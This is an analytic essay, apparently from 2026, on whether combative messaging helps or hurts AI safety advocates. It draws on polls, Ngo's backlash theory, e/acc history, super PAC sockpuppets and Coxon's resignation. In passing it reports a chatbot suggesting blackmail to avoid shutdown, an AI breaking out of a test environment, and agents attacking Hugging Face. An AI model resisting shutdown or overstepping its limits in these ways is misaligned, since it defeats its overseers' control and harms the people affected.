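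Soares admits that he and his friend could both interpret the veto of SB 1047 to fit what they already believed. His stronger evidence is the response to advance copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time. The drafter of SB 1047 said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of what people would accept, but added that bluntness working in 2025 did not mean it would have worked in 2023.

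The endorsements show that some prominent people outside the AI field will publicly support a blunt warning. They are weaker evidence about voters or legislators. Soares reports that few of the famous people he emailed without an introduction responded, and that most elected officials declined to comment, even though some praised the book privately. He was also promoting the book when he wrote. The Engagious tests cast some doubt on his advice to cite Nobel laureates, leading researchers and heads of AI companies, at least with conservatives, although the test script named only businessmen.

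Soares says that by cowardice he means a message's content, not its tone, and he accepts that apparent arrogance can cause a backlash. "AI could kill everyone" is alarming, but it attacks nobody, so it isn't combative in the sense used here. One commenter agreed that speakers should not seem ashamed, but thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it obvious.

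Honesty is a reason to make a combative accusation if the speaker sincerely believes it. Coxon apparently did when he accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and someone who shares that view may feel dishonest discussing only technical standards. But it would also be dishonest for an advocate to call opponents successionists without good reason to think they are.

### Would publicity hurt successionism?

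Successionists themselves seem to think most people would reject their view on hearing it. Vox reports that people at Faggella's symposium knew the view was taboo, and that its reporter could attend only if she named nobody except the keynote speakers. If they are right, safety advocates could weaken the view just by quoting it accurately.

No pollster seems to have asked the public directly whether AI should replace humanity. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely US voters chose between pairs of opposing statements. The institute, which campaigns on this issue, concluded that they overwhelmingly rejected a race "focused on human replacement". But in its declaration, "replacement" covers counsellors, companions and most jobs as well as humanity itself, so voters worried about losing their jobs could give the same answer as those worried about extinction.

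Polls on related questions also suggest strong resistance. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) found that in 2023, 63% of Americans supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, the kind many successionists hope to create. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025), 69% of adults were concerned about that prospect, though 28% were only "somewhat" concerned. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), only about 20% of Americans agreed that generative AI systems can tell right from wrong. Few people, then, see today's AI as morally superior to humans, though a successionist could reply that a worthy successor does not exist yet.

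Practical Ethics' *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a post on an Oxford University blog, describes research in which most people judged human extinction very bad and wanted governments to spend money to prevent it. But most did not judge it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone. They may care more about the people who would die than about the loss of a long future. If so, Faggella's promise that AI would carry consciousness further would do little to console them. This is an inference, since the research did not cover AI successors.

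People who reject replacement don't necessarily reject AI. About half of the Wisconsin respondents disagreed that creating AI is wrong. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), respondents opposed human-level AI only until someone could prove it safe and controllable. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and that more people favoured safeguards than either a ban or no regulation. Independent research from Rutgers, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, also found that majorities of both parties' supporters wanted strict regulation. An advocate who denounced all AI would lose many people who agree that humans should stay in control of it.

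Some people may want less control. According to 98.3 FM The Word's *Four in Ten Young Adults Open to AI-Controlled Government, Survey Finds*, 41% of young adults in a poll for the Heartland Institute, a conservative think tank, favoured giving AI systems a role in government policymaking. A Heartland official attributed this to disillusionment with existing institutions. Letting AI help write policy is far from accepting extinction, and a radio station's summary is weak evidence. But some young people might find the idea of a wiser successor attractive if publicity exposed them to it.

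Pollsters can also get the result they want by choosing their questions and headlines. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank friendly to the technology industry, criticises a survey by Blue Rose Research for leading with the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful. The same survey found that 44% of Americans were optimistic about AI's future and 41% were pessimistic. The two results are compatible, since someone can welcome the AI they use and fear one far more intelligent than any person.

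Even a very unpopular idea may not change many votes. In a poll of 3,008 voters in May and June 2026 by The Argument, an American magazine, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as a top issue. One of the magazine's writers compared this with abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, polls showed that Americans opposed the change, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. If AI follows that pattern, publicity for successionism may matter less than visible harm from AI.

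### Are accelerationists the right target?

The main objection to attacking accelerationists as successionists is that most of them don't appear to want AI to replace humanity. Telling the public otherwise misrepresents them, and an advocate who does it knowingly can no longer claim to be honest.

Supporters of the tactic reply that successionists have influence out of proportion to their numbers, and that a few people with money, laboratories and access to officials could matter more than millions who would find their views repugnant. Vox reports that Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. Andreessen has listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Tan has invested in Verdon's company, which is trying to build highly efficient computers. Staff from think tanks that help shape US AI policy also attended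 Faggella's symposium.

Some of these facts are much stronger evidence than others. Page's remark, as Vox describes it, expresses a successionist view, but investing in efficient computers or admiring writers who hold many other opinions does not. Attendance at the symposium is also weak evidence, because Carson went there to argue the opposite. Vox reports that those present disagreed. Some wanted to extend human life or upload minds, and a biologist hoped to merge people with AI, though he expected only a select group to make the transition. Even the declaration's careful phrase, "altering or replacing humanity", covers both people who want longer lives and people who accept extinction.

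Vox also points to the successionists' political power, but some of its evidence is about a different goal. Andreessen and the investor Peter Thiel favour new cities that corporations would run outside the control of democratic governments. A critic can object to that without thinking that either man wants humanity to end.

The charge may therefore be worth making against named people who have defended replacement and who hold power over AI development or policy. It is easy to rebut when made against accelerationists in general. Andreessen, for example, could quote his own manifesto, and safety advocates would still have to answer the argument about competition with China.

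## Why do others think escalation backfires?

Critics of escalation believe that accelerationists are strong partly because of how safety advocates have behaved. If they are right, a fiercer campaign could create opponents as well as supporters. Richard Ngo made this case in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), a year before he objected to Kulveit's essay. He was mainly concerned with how advocates gain power, but much of his reasoning also applies to combative messages.

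### Why the world resists

Ngo calls a group "structurally power-seeking" if it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power, whatever its motives. Safety advocates raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, try to shape the values of AI systems, recruit students, and favour people who share their worries when hiring and awarding grants. They also try to stop the release of some research and model weights, the numbers that make a trained AI work. Ngo accepts that achieving anything takes some power. But a selfish group might do all the same things, so outsiders can't tell how far to trust the advocates' stated motives.

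Ngo thinks safety advocates seek power more than most advocacy groups do. They judge actions by their consequences, which makes power an obvious means to their goals. They also feel great urgency, often expect everyone else to act too late, and focus on winning over elites. When a commenter asked how he knew they were more power-seeking than, say, the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society, Ngo admitted that movements differ in too many ways to compare easily. His argument doesn't depend on that comparison, because a backlash requires only that outsiders think advocates are seeking power.

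His second claim is that society defends itself against such bids, whatever reasons people give for them. A licensing law, for example, lets somebody decide which models may exist, even if its supporters sincerely fear extinction. Critics have attacked AI developers for withholding models and billionaires for funding so much of the field. Journalists have portrayed AI safety as a conspiracy, AI ethicists have asked whose values the machines will have, and accelerationists have rallied around open-source AI, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run and modify. Ngo considers this suspicion useful, since people who want power often invent good reasons for it afterwards.

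Ngo thinks the damage bad publicity does to advocates' reputation accumulates, though he also says that avoiding bad publicity is often worse than getting it.

The third claim is that these contests will become more extreme. People who took AI seriously early could gain enormous power if it comes to dominate the economy. As others realise this, they will compete for control, and some will be extremely good at it. Ngo later added that anyone who feels responsible for *ensuring* a good outcome will be tempted to control whoever might spoil the plan. When those people resist, the planner worries more and seeks more control, which increases the resistance. He would rather see work that the public regards as legitimate.

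Ngo worked at OpenAI when he wrote this, and several readers objected that his employer was seeking far more power than its critics were. He replied in the post that society already expects companies to seek power and distrusts them for it. The objection doesn't refute his argument, though OpenAI stood to gain if its critics became less ambitious.

The theory implies that combative messages can help or hurt safety advocates. Exposing a company's hidden influence over a law turns public suspicion of power against the company, but denouncing accelerationists as enemies of humanity while asking for authority over their work invites the same suspicion of the advocates.

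### Did safety proposals make e/acc a political force?

In the comments, Ngo applied his theory to e/acc. He thought hostility to open-source AI had played a significant role, perhaps the largest, in turning it from random anonymous accounts into an organised political force. "It's much easier to form a movement when you have an enemy", he wrote. He mentioned that e/acc used flags to dare the authorities to "come and take" the chips used to train AI. He also knew libertarians who had no interest in online memes but had moved towards e/acc because they too opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill.

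When another commenter asked for more evidence, Ngo answered that "no legible evidence" came to mind, meaning nothing that others could easily check. He was relying on his impressions as one of the few people with close social ties to both camps.

The order of events provides a partial check. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Verdon announced e/acc in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT and ten months before the first famous call for a pause. Proposals to restrict AI therefore did not create the movement, although its founders chose effective altruism as an adversary from the start. Their language also fits Ngo's theory. Bayeslord said e/acc supported work on making AI reliable but wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

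On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. On 16 May, Altman suggested to the US Senate that the government license the most powerful models, and on 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the statement on extinction risk. Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June. He answered fears about jobs, attacked the extinction warnings and demanded that open-source AI be free to spread. This looks like a response to the safety campaign, but his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI, so he may also have had a commercial motive.

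His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* followed on 16 October. It treats ideas including "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "social responsibility" as enemies. AI safety advocates probably did not provoke his dislike of sustainability. The New Atlantis likewise links e/acc's wider appeal with a public backlash against technology companies that was already under way in the 2010s, and notes that many of e/acc's new admirers did not work on AI.

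Open-source AI was becoming a point of conflict by then. In September, protesters outside Meta's San Francisco office had objected to the release of its model weights. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order that required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and began a consultation on open weights. In this case, opposition did closely follow a specific proposal, as Andreessen and other technologists wrote to Biden within days to warn him against restricting open-source AI.

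On 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors who removed him had ties to effective altruism, so accelerationists blamed the movement, although the board had not cited a safety dispute. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. The episode fits Ngo's theory, because people saw a small group using its power over a company. But the staff also had a strong financial reason to want Altman back, since many had been about to sell shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion.

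On 14 December, Ben Horowitz announced that the firm would fund political candidates who supported technology and oppose those who wanted to restrict it. The pledge was the clearest step yet from argument to election spending, and it covered far more than AI. The firm was also backing Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, Daniel Eth describes the AI industry's later super PAC as a copy of Fairshake. Investors had therefore developed this way of fighting regulation in a dispute that was not about AI safety.

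State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, with the political arm of the Center for AI Safety as a co-sponsor. Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Meta, Google and OpenAI all opposed it. So did some academics and independent developers, who feared that nobody would publish a model if they could be liable for what strangers did with it. The drafters narrowed the bill, partly to protect open-source developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. During this fight, on 16 July, Andreessen and Horowitz had announced their support for Donald Trump, citing the regulation of cryptocurrency and AI and a proposed tax on unrealised investment gains.

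This sequence cannot settle the dispute, because ChatGPT's success increased both the fear of AI and the money at stake. Commercial interest best explains who paid for the opposition and why it took the form of an election fund, while safety proposals better explain why it chose its target and why people with little to gain financially supported it. Ngo is probably right that the proposals helped opponents organise, but the record does not show that they were a bigger cause than money.

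The pause letter may also have come too early. A commenter on a later talk by Ngo quoted a post on X arguing that the letter should not have come out until spring 2026, because a pause will be possible only when ordinary people, like the person ahead of you in the queue at the driving licence office, are scared. The commenter thought that acting before the public cared had helped to divide people over AI. But the letter did not prevent the widespread alarm of September 2026, and nobody knows whether that alarm would have been greater without it.

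### Would the industry have fought anyway?

One commenter told Ngo that a movement devoted to building AI as fast as possible would fight any serious limit on it, so if advocates had never mentioned open-source AI or SB 1047, the next proposal would have united their opponents instead. Another made a similar point about environmentalism, saying some backlash was inevitable because it makes polluters pay for damage they used to cause for free.

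Ngo replied that discontent often lasts for years without producing an organisation. Silicon Valley had quarrelled with Democrats for most of a decade before it organised against them, and its enthusiasm for innovation could have led it to a political movement with no strong views on AI. He cited Vivek Ramaswamy, a Republican politician who opposed regulation but had not made AI a central issue. This shows that the timing and form of the opposition were not inevitable, but not that an industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars would have accepted costly rules from more tactful advocates.

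Mike Levine made a broader objection in a discussion of *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, an essay about money and politics in effective altruism. He argued that blaming safety advocates for starting the conflict assumes that "unfettered industry is the natural order of things" and that any attempt to oversee it is an act of aggression. He thought commercial interests and an ideological dislike of responsibility had always been there, and that advocates had only "activated and organized" the opposition.

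Levine agrees with Ngo more than his tone suggests, since both thought that advocates had helped turn scattered discontent into an organisation. They differ more over blame. An advocate can have a moral right to propose a law and still be unwise to propose it in a way that unites its opponents. Levine allowed that seeking influence might have been strategically harmful.

He also doubted that opponents choose targets for being power-hungry. He believed they attack effective altruism because they think it will help them win, and would do so even if its members sought no influence. His example was an attack on Alex Bores, a New York politician who had co-sponsored an AI safety law. The attackers called Bores too close to the data company Palantir, yet some of their own money came from Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded it. If opponents will use any accusation that works, restraint gives advocates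 little protection, though it may still matter to listeners, who can compare the accusation with what they have seen advocates do.

A later reviewer of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* accepted Ngo's facts but scored the post zero for usefulness. The reviewer thought that American politics makes almost any prominent issue divisive, and that advocates must therefore accept some division to get the attention that laws require. A reader of the post on the EA Forum went further and concluded that advocates should also get better at winning power struggles. Ngo's third claim is a reason for caution about this, because the advocates' opponents can recruit specialists too, often with more money.

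Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* complains, as Elmore does, that advocates worked behind the scenes for too long. But it also criticises the idea that a small group of very clever people could save the world without anyone's permission, which is close to what worried Ngo. He expected the public to see private influence as more of a bid for power than efforts to inform them. His argument is therefore compatible with a large public campaign, provided it doesn't treat everyone who disagrees as an obstacle.

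### Why ridicule helps both sides

Even an attack that provokes no backlash may be a poor way to find out who is right. After the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's first election, some writers concluded that facts were failing and recommended vivid stories and emotional appeals instead. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander pointed out that anyone can use those. A health agency can film a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man whose cancer came from asbestos. Alexander assumed that equally good film-makers would make equally convincing films, whatever the truth about smoking.

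The difference between his two kinds of weapon can be written as a ratio:

R = P(the audience is persuaded | the claim is true) / P(the audience is persuaded | the claim is false)

A weapon is symmetric if R is 1, and Alexander's examples are documentaries, rhetoric and violence. It is asymmetric in favour of truth if R is greater than 1. He believes this is the case for logical debate between people who listen to each other, because the side that is right can usually find better evidence. With symmetric weapons, he says, the best that people who are right can hope for is "to win by coincidence", when they happen to have the better speaker. He expects them to win about half the time on average.

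Alexander does not discuss ridicule separately, but it belongs with rhetoric because it can work whether or not the person using it is right. "Doomer" is just as easy to say whether or not AI is about to kill everyone, and "AI Replacement is Literally Fascism" would be just as catchy if successionists were right. Exposing an opponent's interests is a partial exception, since reporters can check who paid for a campaign.

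Real debate is harder to arrange. Alexander wants both people to have chosen to take part, respect each other, stay on one subject and talk without an audience cheering for the sharpest reply. Most arguments on X meet none of these conditions. He also offers some evidence that patient argument works. Several Trump supporters told him that his essay against Trump was the best case they had read, though they hadn't changed their votes. Two research teams ran a joint study because they disagreed about whether correcting false beliefs makes people cling to them, and found that it generally doesn't. Safety advocates therefore have no good reason to abandon refutation as futile.

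Alexander says people should use symmetric weapons because their opponents will, and warns only against mistaking them for a long-term solution. Haiku, who defended the line about "sick freaks", could agree with that. But debate changes minds slowly, and someone who expects superhuman AI within three years may not want to wait. An accelerationist can be just as impatient, and Andreessen's manifesto claims that slowing AI will cause deaths. Both sides can therefore use urgency to justify symmetric weapons.

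A symmetric weapon can also favour whichever side has more money or an easier target. Accelerationists can pay for more advertising, and extinction by AI is easy to mock because it still sounds like science fiction to many people. Successionism is easy to mock too, but most accelerationists don't hold it. Alexander has even questioned whether argument always favours truth. In *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*, he considers how people can reason themselves out of useful traditions that nobody knows how to defend.

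### What fighting does to a movement's judgement

Yudkowsky warned in 2007 that people in political fights treat arguments as soldiers. They defend every argument on their own side and attack every argument on the other, because anything else feels like betrayal. A movement that thinks this way will find it hard to notice its own mistakes.

Ngo believed this was already happening in the quarrel over open-source AI, where an "us vs them" mentality made it harder to find the truth. He argued that anyone who mainly fears AI built by large companies or governments should more or less ignore open-source models, and compared fighting them to putting out candles while the house burns. If that is correct, safety advocates made enemies for very little extra safety. He accepted that the fight made sense for people who fear many competing AIs, though he thought they were mistaken about the danger.

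In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, a talk to effective altruists, Ngo (2025) used environmentalism as a warning. He blamed environmentalists for blocking nuclear power, which could have limited climate change, and golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. He also credited them with helping to finance solar power, and told the audience to take his criticisms at about 80% strength. He thought the AI safety movement might do comparable harm if it slowed research into how AI models work by blocking open-source models, or if badly written rules obstructed safety techniques.

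A commenter objected that fossil fuel companies had caused climate change, and that environmentalists had gone wrong by rejecting solutions that seemed unnatural. Ngo himself blamed a mindset unsuited to acting on a global scale. Neither explanation gives hostility much of a role. Environmentalism shows that a well-intentioned movement can do serious damage, but it is weak evidence that combative messages cause that damage.

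Anton Leicht, in *The flood*, gives an example closer to the present dispute. A draft federal law would have strengthened and funded the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but also overridden many state AI laws. Leicht thought safety advocates had reasons both to welcome it and to hold out for a better deal. Prominent safety groups instead rejected it forcefully and called it proof of industry capture. We can't tell from their public statements whether they stopped weighing its benefits because the industry wanted it, or weighed them privately and decided that a loud refusal would win more concessions.

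Political fights can also discourage people from criticising their own side. *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* describes a post its writer drafted in 2022, "Concerns about the Carrick Flynn campaign", about an effective altruist's run for Congress. The writer felt that the money then pouring into the movement was degrading its norms, but kept such feelings private and later regretted it. This is one person's memory, and the writer does not blame combative messages.

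Restraint also affects judgement. The guests at Soares' dinner had grown used to softening their warnings, and people who work for AI companies, as Ngo did, face the builder's dilemma that Kulveit described. A useful study would compare the accuracy of advocates' forecasts before and after their organisations began campaigning, but nobody seems to have done one.

### Tactics that defeat their own aims

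Accelerationists can provoke a backlash too. According to The New Atlantis, the musician Grimes told e/acc's founders in March 2023 that their language was frightening people and causing non-profits to "agitate for government regulation". Ngo makes the reverse accusation about safety advocates. Kelsey Piper's *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Bores gained support after the accelerationists' super PAC attacked him that year.

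Will Petillo took this thought to an extreme in *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*, an April Fools' essay. He assumed that public opinion decides which AI policies are possible, and that visible disasters move it most. Nuclear power is statistically safer than fossil fuels, he wrote, but the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima held it back for decades. He concluded that accelerationists should want safety rules now, because a catastrophe could slow AI for far longer than the rules would.

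The same reasoning also supports a much darker strategy, in which safety advocates let development race ahead and wait for an accident. Petillo compared modest rules to equipping a car for rough ground so that it can drive more smoothly off a cliff. Such rules might prevent the small disasters that would frighten the public, while doing nothing about a superintelligent AI whose danger becomes clear only when it is too late.

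Petillo disowned the conclusion at the end of the essay. He warned that clever schemes in complex systems can have irreversible consequences, but admitted that this was a weak rebuttal. Stronger objections are that the first accident might be the fatal one, that an advocate who welcomed a smaller one would be accepting deaths for the sake of publicity, and that the public might respond by demanding the wrong rules. One commenter added that the nuclear accidents involved civilian power, so they are weak evidence about whether a disaster would stop an arms race.

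The advice to accelerationists is more convincing, and another commenter sincerely endorsed it. Accelerationists could follow it without deceiving anyone or hoping for a disaster, since someone who wants the benefits of AI as soon as possible can openly support rules that make a catastrophe less likely. Doing so makes sense only if the rules are not too burdensome and investors care more about AI's progress over decades than about returns in the next few years.

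## How were the contests of 2025 and 2026 fought?

From 2025, both sides had the money to hire creators, run advertisements and intervene in elections. In many of their messages, they accused each other of being bought.

### Labels

In May 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, complained on *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts, that Anthropic kept publishing the most sensational version of legitimate worries about AI. He accepted that superintelligence might escape human control and that many people might lose their jobs, but he saw no evidence for that level of alarm and suspected "an agenda". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article sympathetic to Sacks, traces how he developed the accusation. By October he was calling Anthropic's conduct a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory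 capture means that a regulated industry gains control of the rules and uses them to benefit itself, for example by imposing costs that smaller rivals can't bear.

Sacks was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared humanity to a child who is afraid of the shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds that they really are creatures. Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack perplexing, and Amodei answered it at more length the following week. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law on AI transparency, and Amodei said the company had proposed an early version of the law's exemption for firms with annual revenue below $500 million. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. This is a good answer to the claim about small rivals, but it doesn't rule out that Anthropic gains from rules that bind its large competitors,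 especially if Anthropic already follows those rules and the competitors don't.

In August 2026, Sacks attacked a proposal for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers police themselves. He said that Amodei and Hassabis were behind it, and called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that it would be a government agency in disguise, that new models would wait in line for its tests, and that China would win. The nickname is mocking, but people can check his claim about delay by asking how long the tests would take.

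The phrase "doomer cult" contains no such claim. The website Dossier uses it in an article that also calls safety advocates "ideological fanatics" and says, without giving an example, that plenty of them have advocated "terrorist-like behavior". But the article grants that most of them sincerely believe what they say. Its main complaint, which doesn't depend on the insults, is that both the activists and Anthropic want a small class of approved people to control AI. This is close to Ngo's point about seeking power.

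Sacks also blamed the public's dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", meaning a network of wealthy donors and the groups they fund. In Fortune (2025), an effective altruist named Adelstein replied that rich people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". He answered the word "cult" by joking that he would like to see one that saved 50,000 lives a year. The joke leaves open whether the donors have too much influence over those groups.

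Larry Page called Musk a "speciesist" in 2015. The word belongs to the argument over successionism, where the usual positions can reverse. Sacks, an accelerationist, has said that his "biggest worry" is a company training a superintelligence to regard itself as a new species with moral status, free to reject human instructions. He called this a recipe for Frankenstein and accused Anthropic of it. He is defending human control against a company that many safety advocates admire. Campaigners who treat accelerationists and successionists as one group would have trouble explaining his position.

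### Exposés

Accusations about funding became more specific in the same month as Sacks' charge. Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had separately alleged that some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. The advocates called this an attempt to intimidate critics. Kwon was defending subpoenas that OpenAI had sent to non-profit groups during its legal fight with Musk. One recipient was The Midas Project, a watchdog run by Tyler Johnston. He has since written several of the safety side's most detailed exposés for the watchdog's publication, *Model Republic*.

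Johnston's *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (8 January 2026) surveyed 18 of the venture capital firm's "most notorious" investments. They included a bot farm that passes off AI-generated advertisements as real people's posts, companion apps that Johnston linked to suicide, and a site hosting thousands of models for making deepfakes, 96% of them aimed at identifiable women. He listed these alongside the tens of millions of dollars the firm was spending to influence AI policy. The survey is relevant to whether the public can rely on investors to restrain harmful products without regulation. It doesn't refute Andreessen's economic arguments, and because Johnston chose the worst cases, it can't show what the firm's investments are usually like.

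Nine days later, in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston pointed to suspicious similarities in posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale. The posts attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Similar wording is better evidence of coordination than a shared opinion, since people who independently dislike a bill seldom describe it the same way. But it doesn't show who supplied the wording, and in the title Johnston only asks whether anyone had paid the influencers.

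The best-timed exposé of the safety camp was *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), by the software engineer Ian Duncan. It covers the rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings and produced many safety advocates. Duncan accuses the community of incubating "salvation stories, abusive experiments, race science" and a fondness for autocracy, and traces its money and its route into government. He published on 16 September, when AI risk was leading the news, and argues that this history matters because the community's former members now want the public to trust them.

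Duncan's reason for raising the history is fair but limited. Anyone deciding whether to let these people inspect AI companies can reasonably ask how they have used authority before. But their past has no bearing on whether an AI system can break out of a test environment, which investigators can establish from its records.

### Paid creators and false accounts

Safety donors spent the previous decade trying to persuade elite institutions, but by 2026 some of their money was going to video creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme that supported about a dozen established creators and required 60% of their output to concern AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects through a programme that planned to spend $100,000 a month.

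Viewing figures from ControlAI, a British non-profit, show why the strategy changed. The videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of Hank Green's science programme *SciShow* drew 1.8 million. Green told the newspaper that he took the arguments seriously but leaned towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill everyone. A campaign can pay to reach a creator's audience even when the creator is unconvinced, but viewers may notice that the creator doesn't fully agree.

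Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, described how much depends on a title. His video about an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail buried in Anthropic's paper. The video then reached 10 million views. But people who saw only the title might think that an AI had killed someone.

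In July 2026 nearly 60 creators, many of them beginners, moved into a converted hotel in Berkeley for a month-long residency called Plz Don't Kill Us. According to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, MIRI paid part of the cost. The residents lived rent-free and had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day or leave. The videos could be about anything but could not be needlessly cruel or "neglectfully misinformed", and the organisers tried hard to convince residents that they did not have to mention AI. One mentor said the idea came partly from their own speech telling MIRI's supporters that "everyone hates you guys".

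The residency was therefore meant mainly to find livelier messengers and form friendships with people who might become famous, and had little to do with producing material for attacks. One organiser, a MIRI employee, said they could call on these creators if they ever needed to. That part of the plan deserves some of the suspicion that safety advocates direct at industry influencers, because followers who come for jokes or fashion may not know about the creators' connection to the organisers. The residency was also easy to ridicule. Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site, drew attention to an application question about sex with a cow, and Transformer reported seeing people queue to be waterboarded at a "torture potluck", though the organisers said they had learned of the waterboarding only afterwards.

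In *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston linked several false accounts to the network around Leading the Future, the largest accelerationist super PAC. One, an X page called "Doomers are dumb", appeared in July 2025, ten days after the network's non-profit arm, Build American AI, filed its founding papers in Nevada. At first the page posted generic jokes. In October, around the time Build American AI began to campaign publicly, it began posting about AI and quarrelling with "Jonathan Doomer", a supposed AI sceptic whose own posts about AI started the same day.

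These dates suggest a connection, and the quarrel looks staged. If both accounts belonged to the same people, readers were watching an argument with no real opponent. A sponsored video is less deceptive if viewers know who paid for it, because they can discount what they hear.

### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, was a 27-year-old mathematician who had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In a thread on X he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic understood them but believed it had to win the race because nobody else would behave responsibly.

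International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* identifies the sentence that spread as Coxon's claim that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within the next ten years. He added that today's models could not do it and that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. His reply confirms that some senior people hold this belief, but as Coxon's own remark about OpenAI implies, the claim is too broad if it means everyone who builds AI.

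By 25 September the thread had 173 million views. Earlier departures had attracted far less attention, and Fortune (2026) attributes the difference to public opinion. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, people still marvelled at ChatGPT and few objected to data centres. When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, the public largely saw it as internal company drama. Three polling organisations found that opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March 2026. Coxon was writing for people who already had a grievance, two months after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

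His success is therefore weak evidence about whether denunciation works. He did denounce both companies, but the sentence that spread was about what their employees believed, and a calmer resignation might have done as well that week. His lack of a financial stake may also have helped. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left before any of his shares vested, so he gained nothing by exaggerating the power of its products. That weakened the familiar reply that warnings of extinction are marketing.

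Journalists with no stake in accelerationism also criticised Coxon. Taylor Lorenz, who had helped expose the sockpuppets in June, accused him in Fortune (2026) of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" because he offered no specific examples of negligence. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon had disclosed nothing that wasn't already public. Coxon partly confirmed this when he told Axios that he had never seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He feared what the pressure to race would lead it to do later. "Gambling with our lives" describes that fear accurately, but some readers may have thought he had witnessed misconduct.

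His proposals were milder than his language. *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he wanted more coordination across the industry and thought that safety decisions should not stay inside companies. He also raised the idea of a temporary ban on making models more capable, and asked researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence whose mind they did not understand.

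On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the Indian news agency ANI, he set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had endorsed the idea of pacing. The essay proposed policies and was not combative in the sense used here, but it made Anthropic and its allies a target.

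Conservative commentators had already begun criticizing Coxon. On 10 September The Daily Wire (2026) mocked his portrayal as a brave Good Samaritan and called him "this random guy" who had suddenly appeared on almost every television station. Other critics called safety advocates woke, tied them to effective altruism or searched their pasts for embarrassing material.

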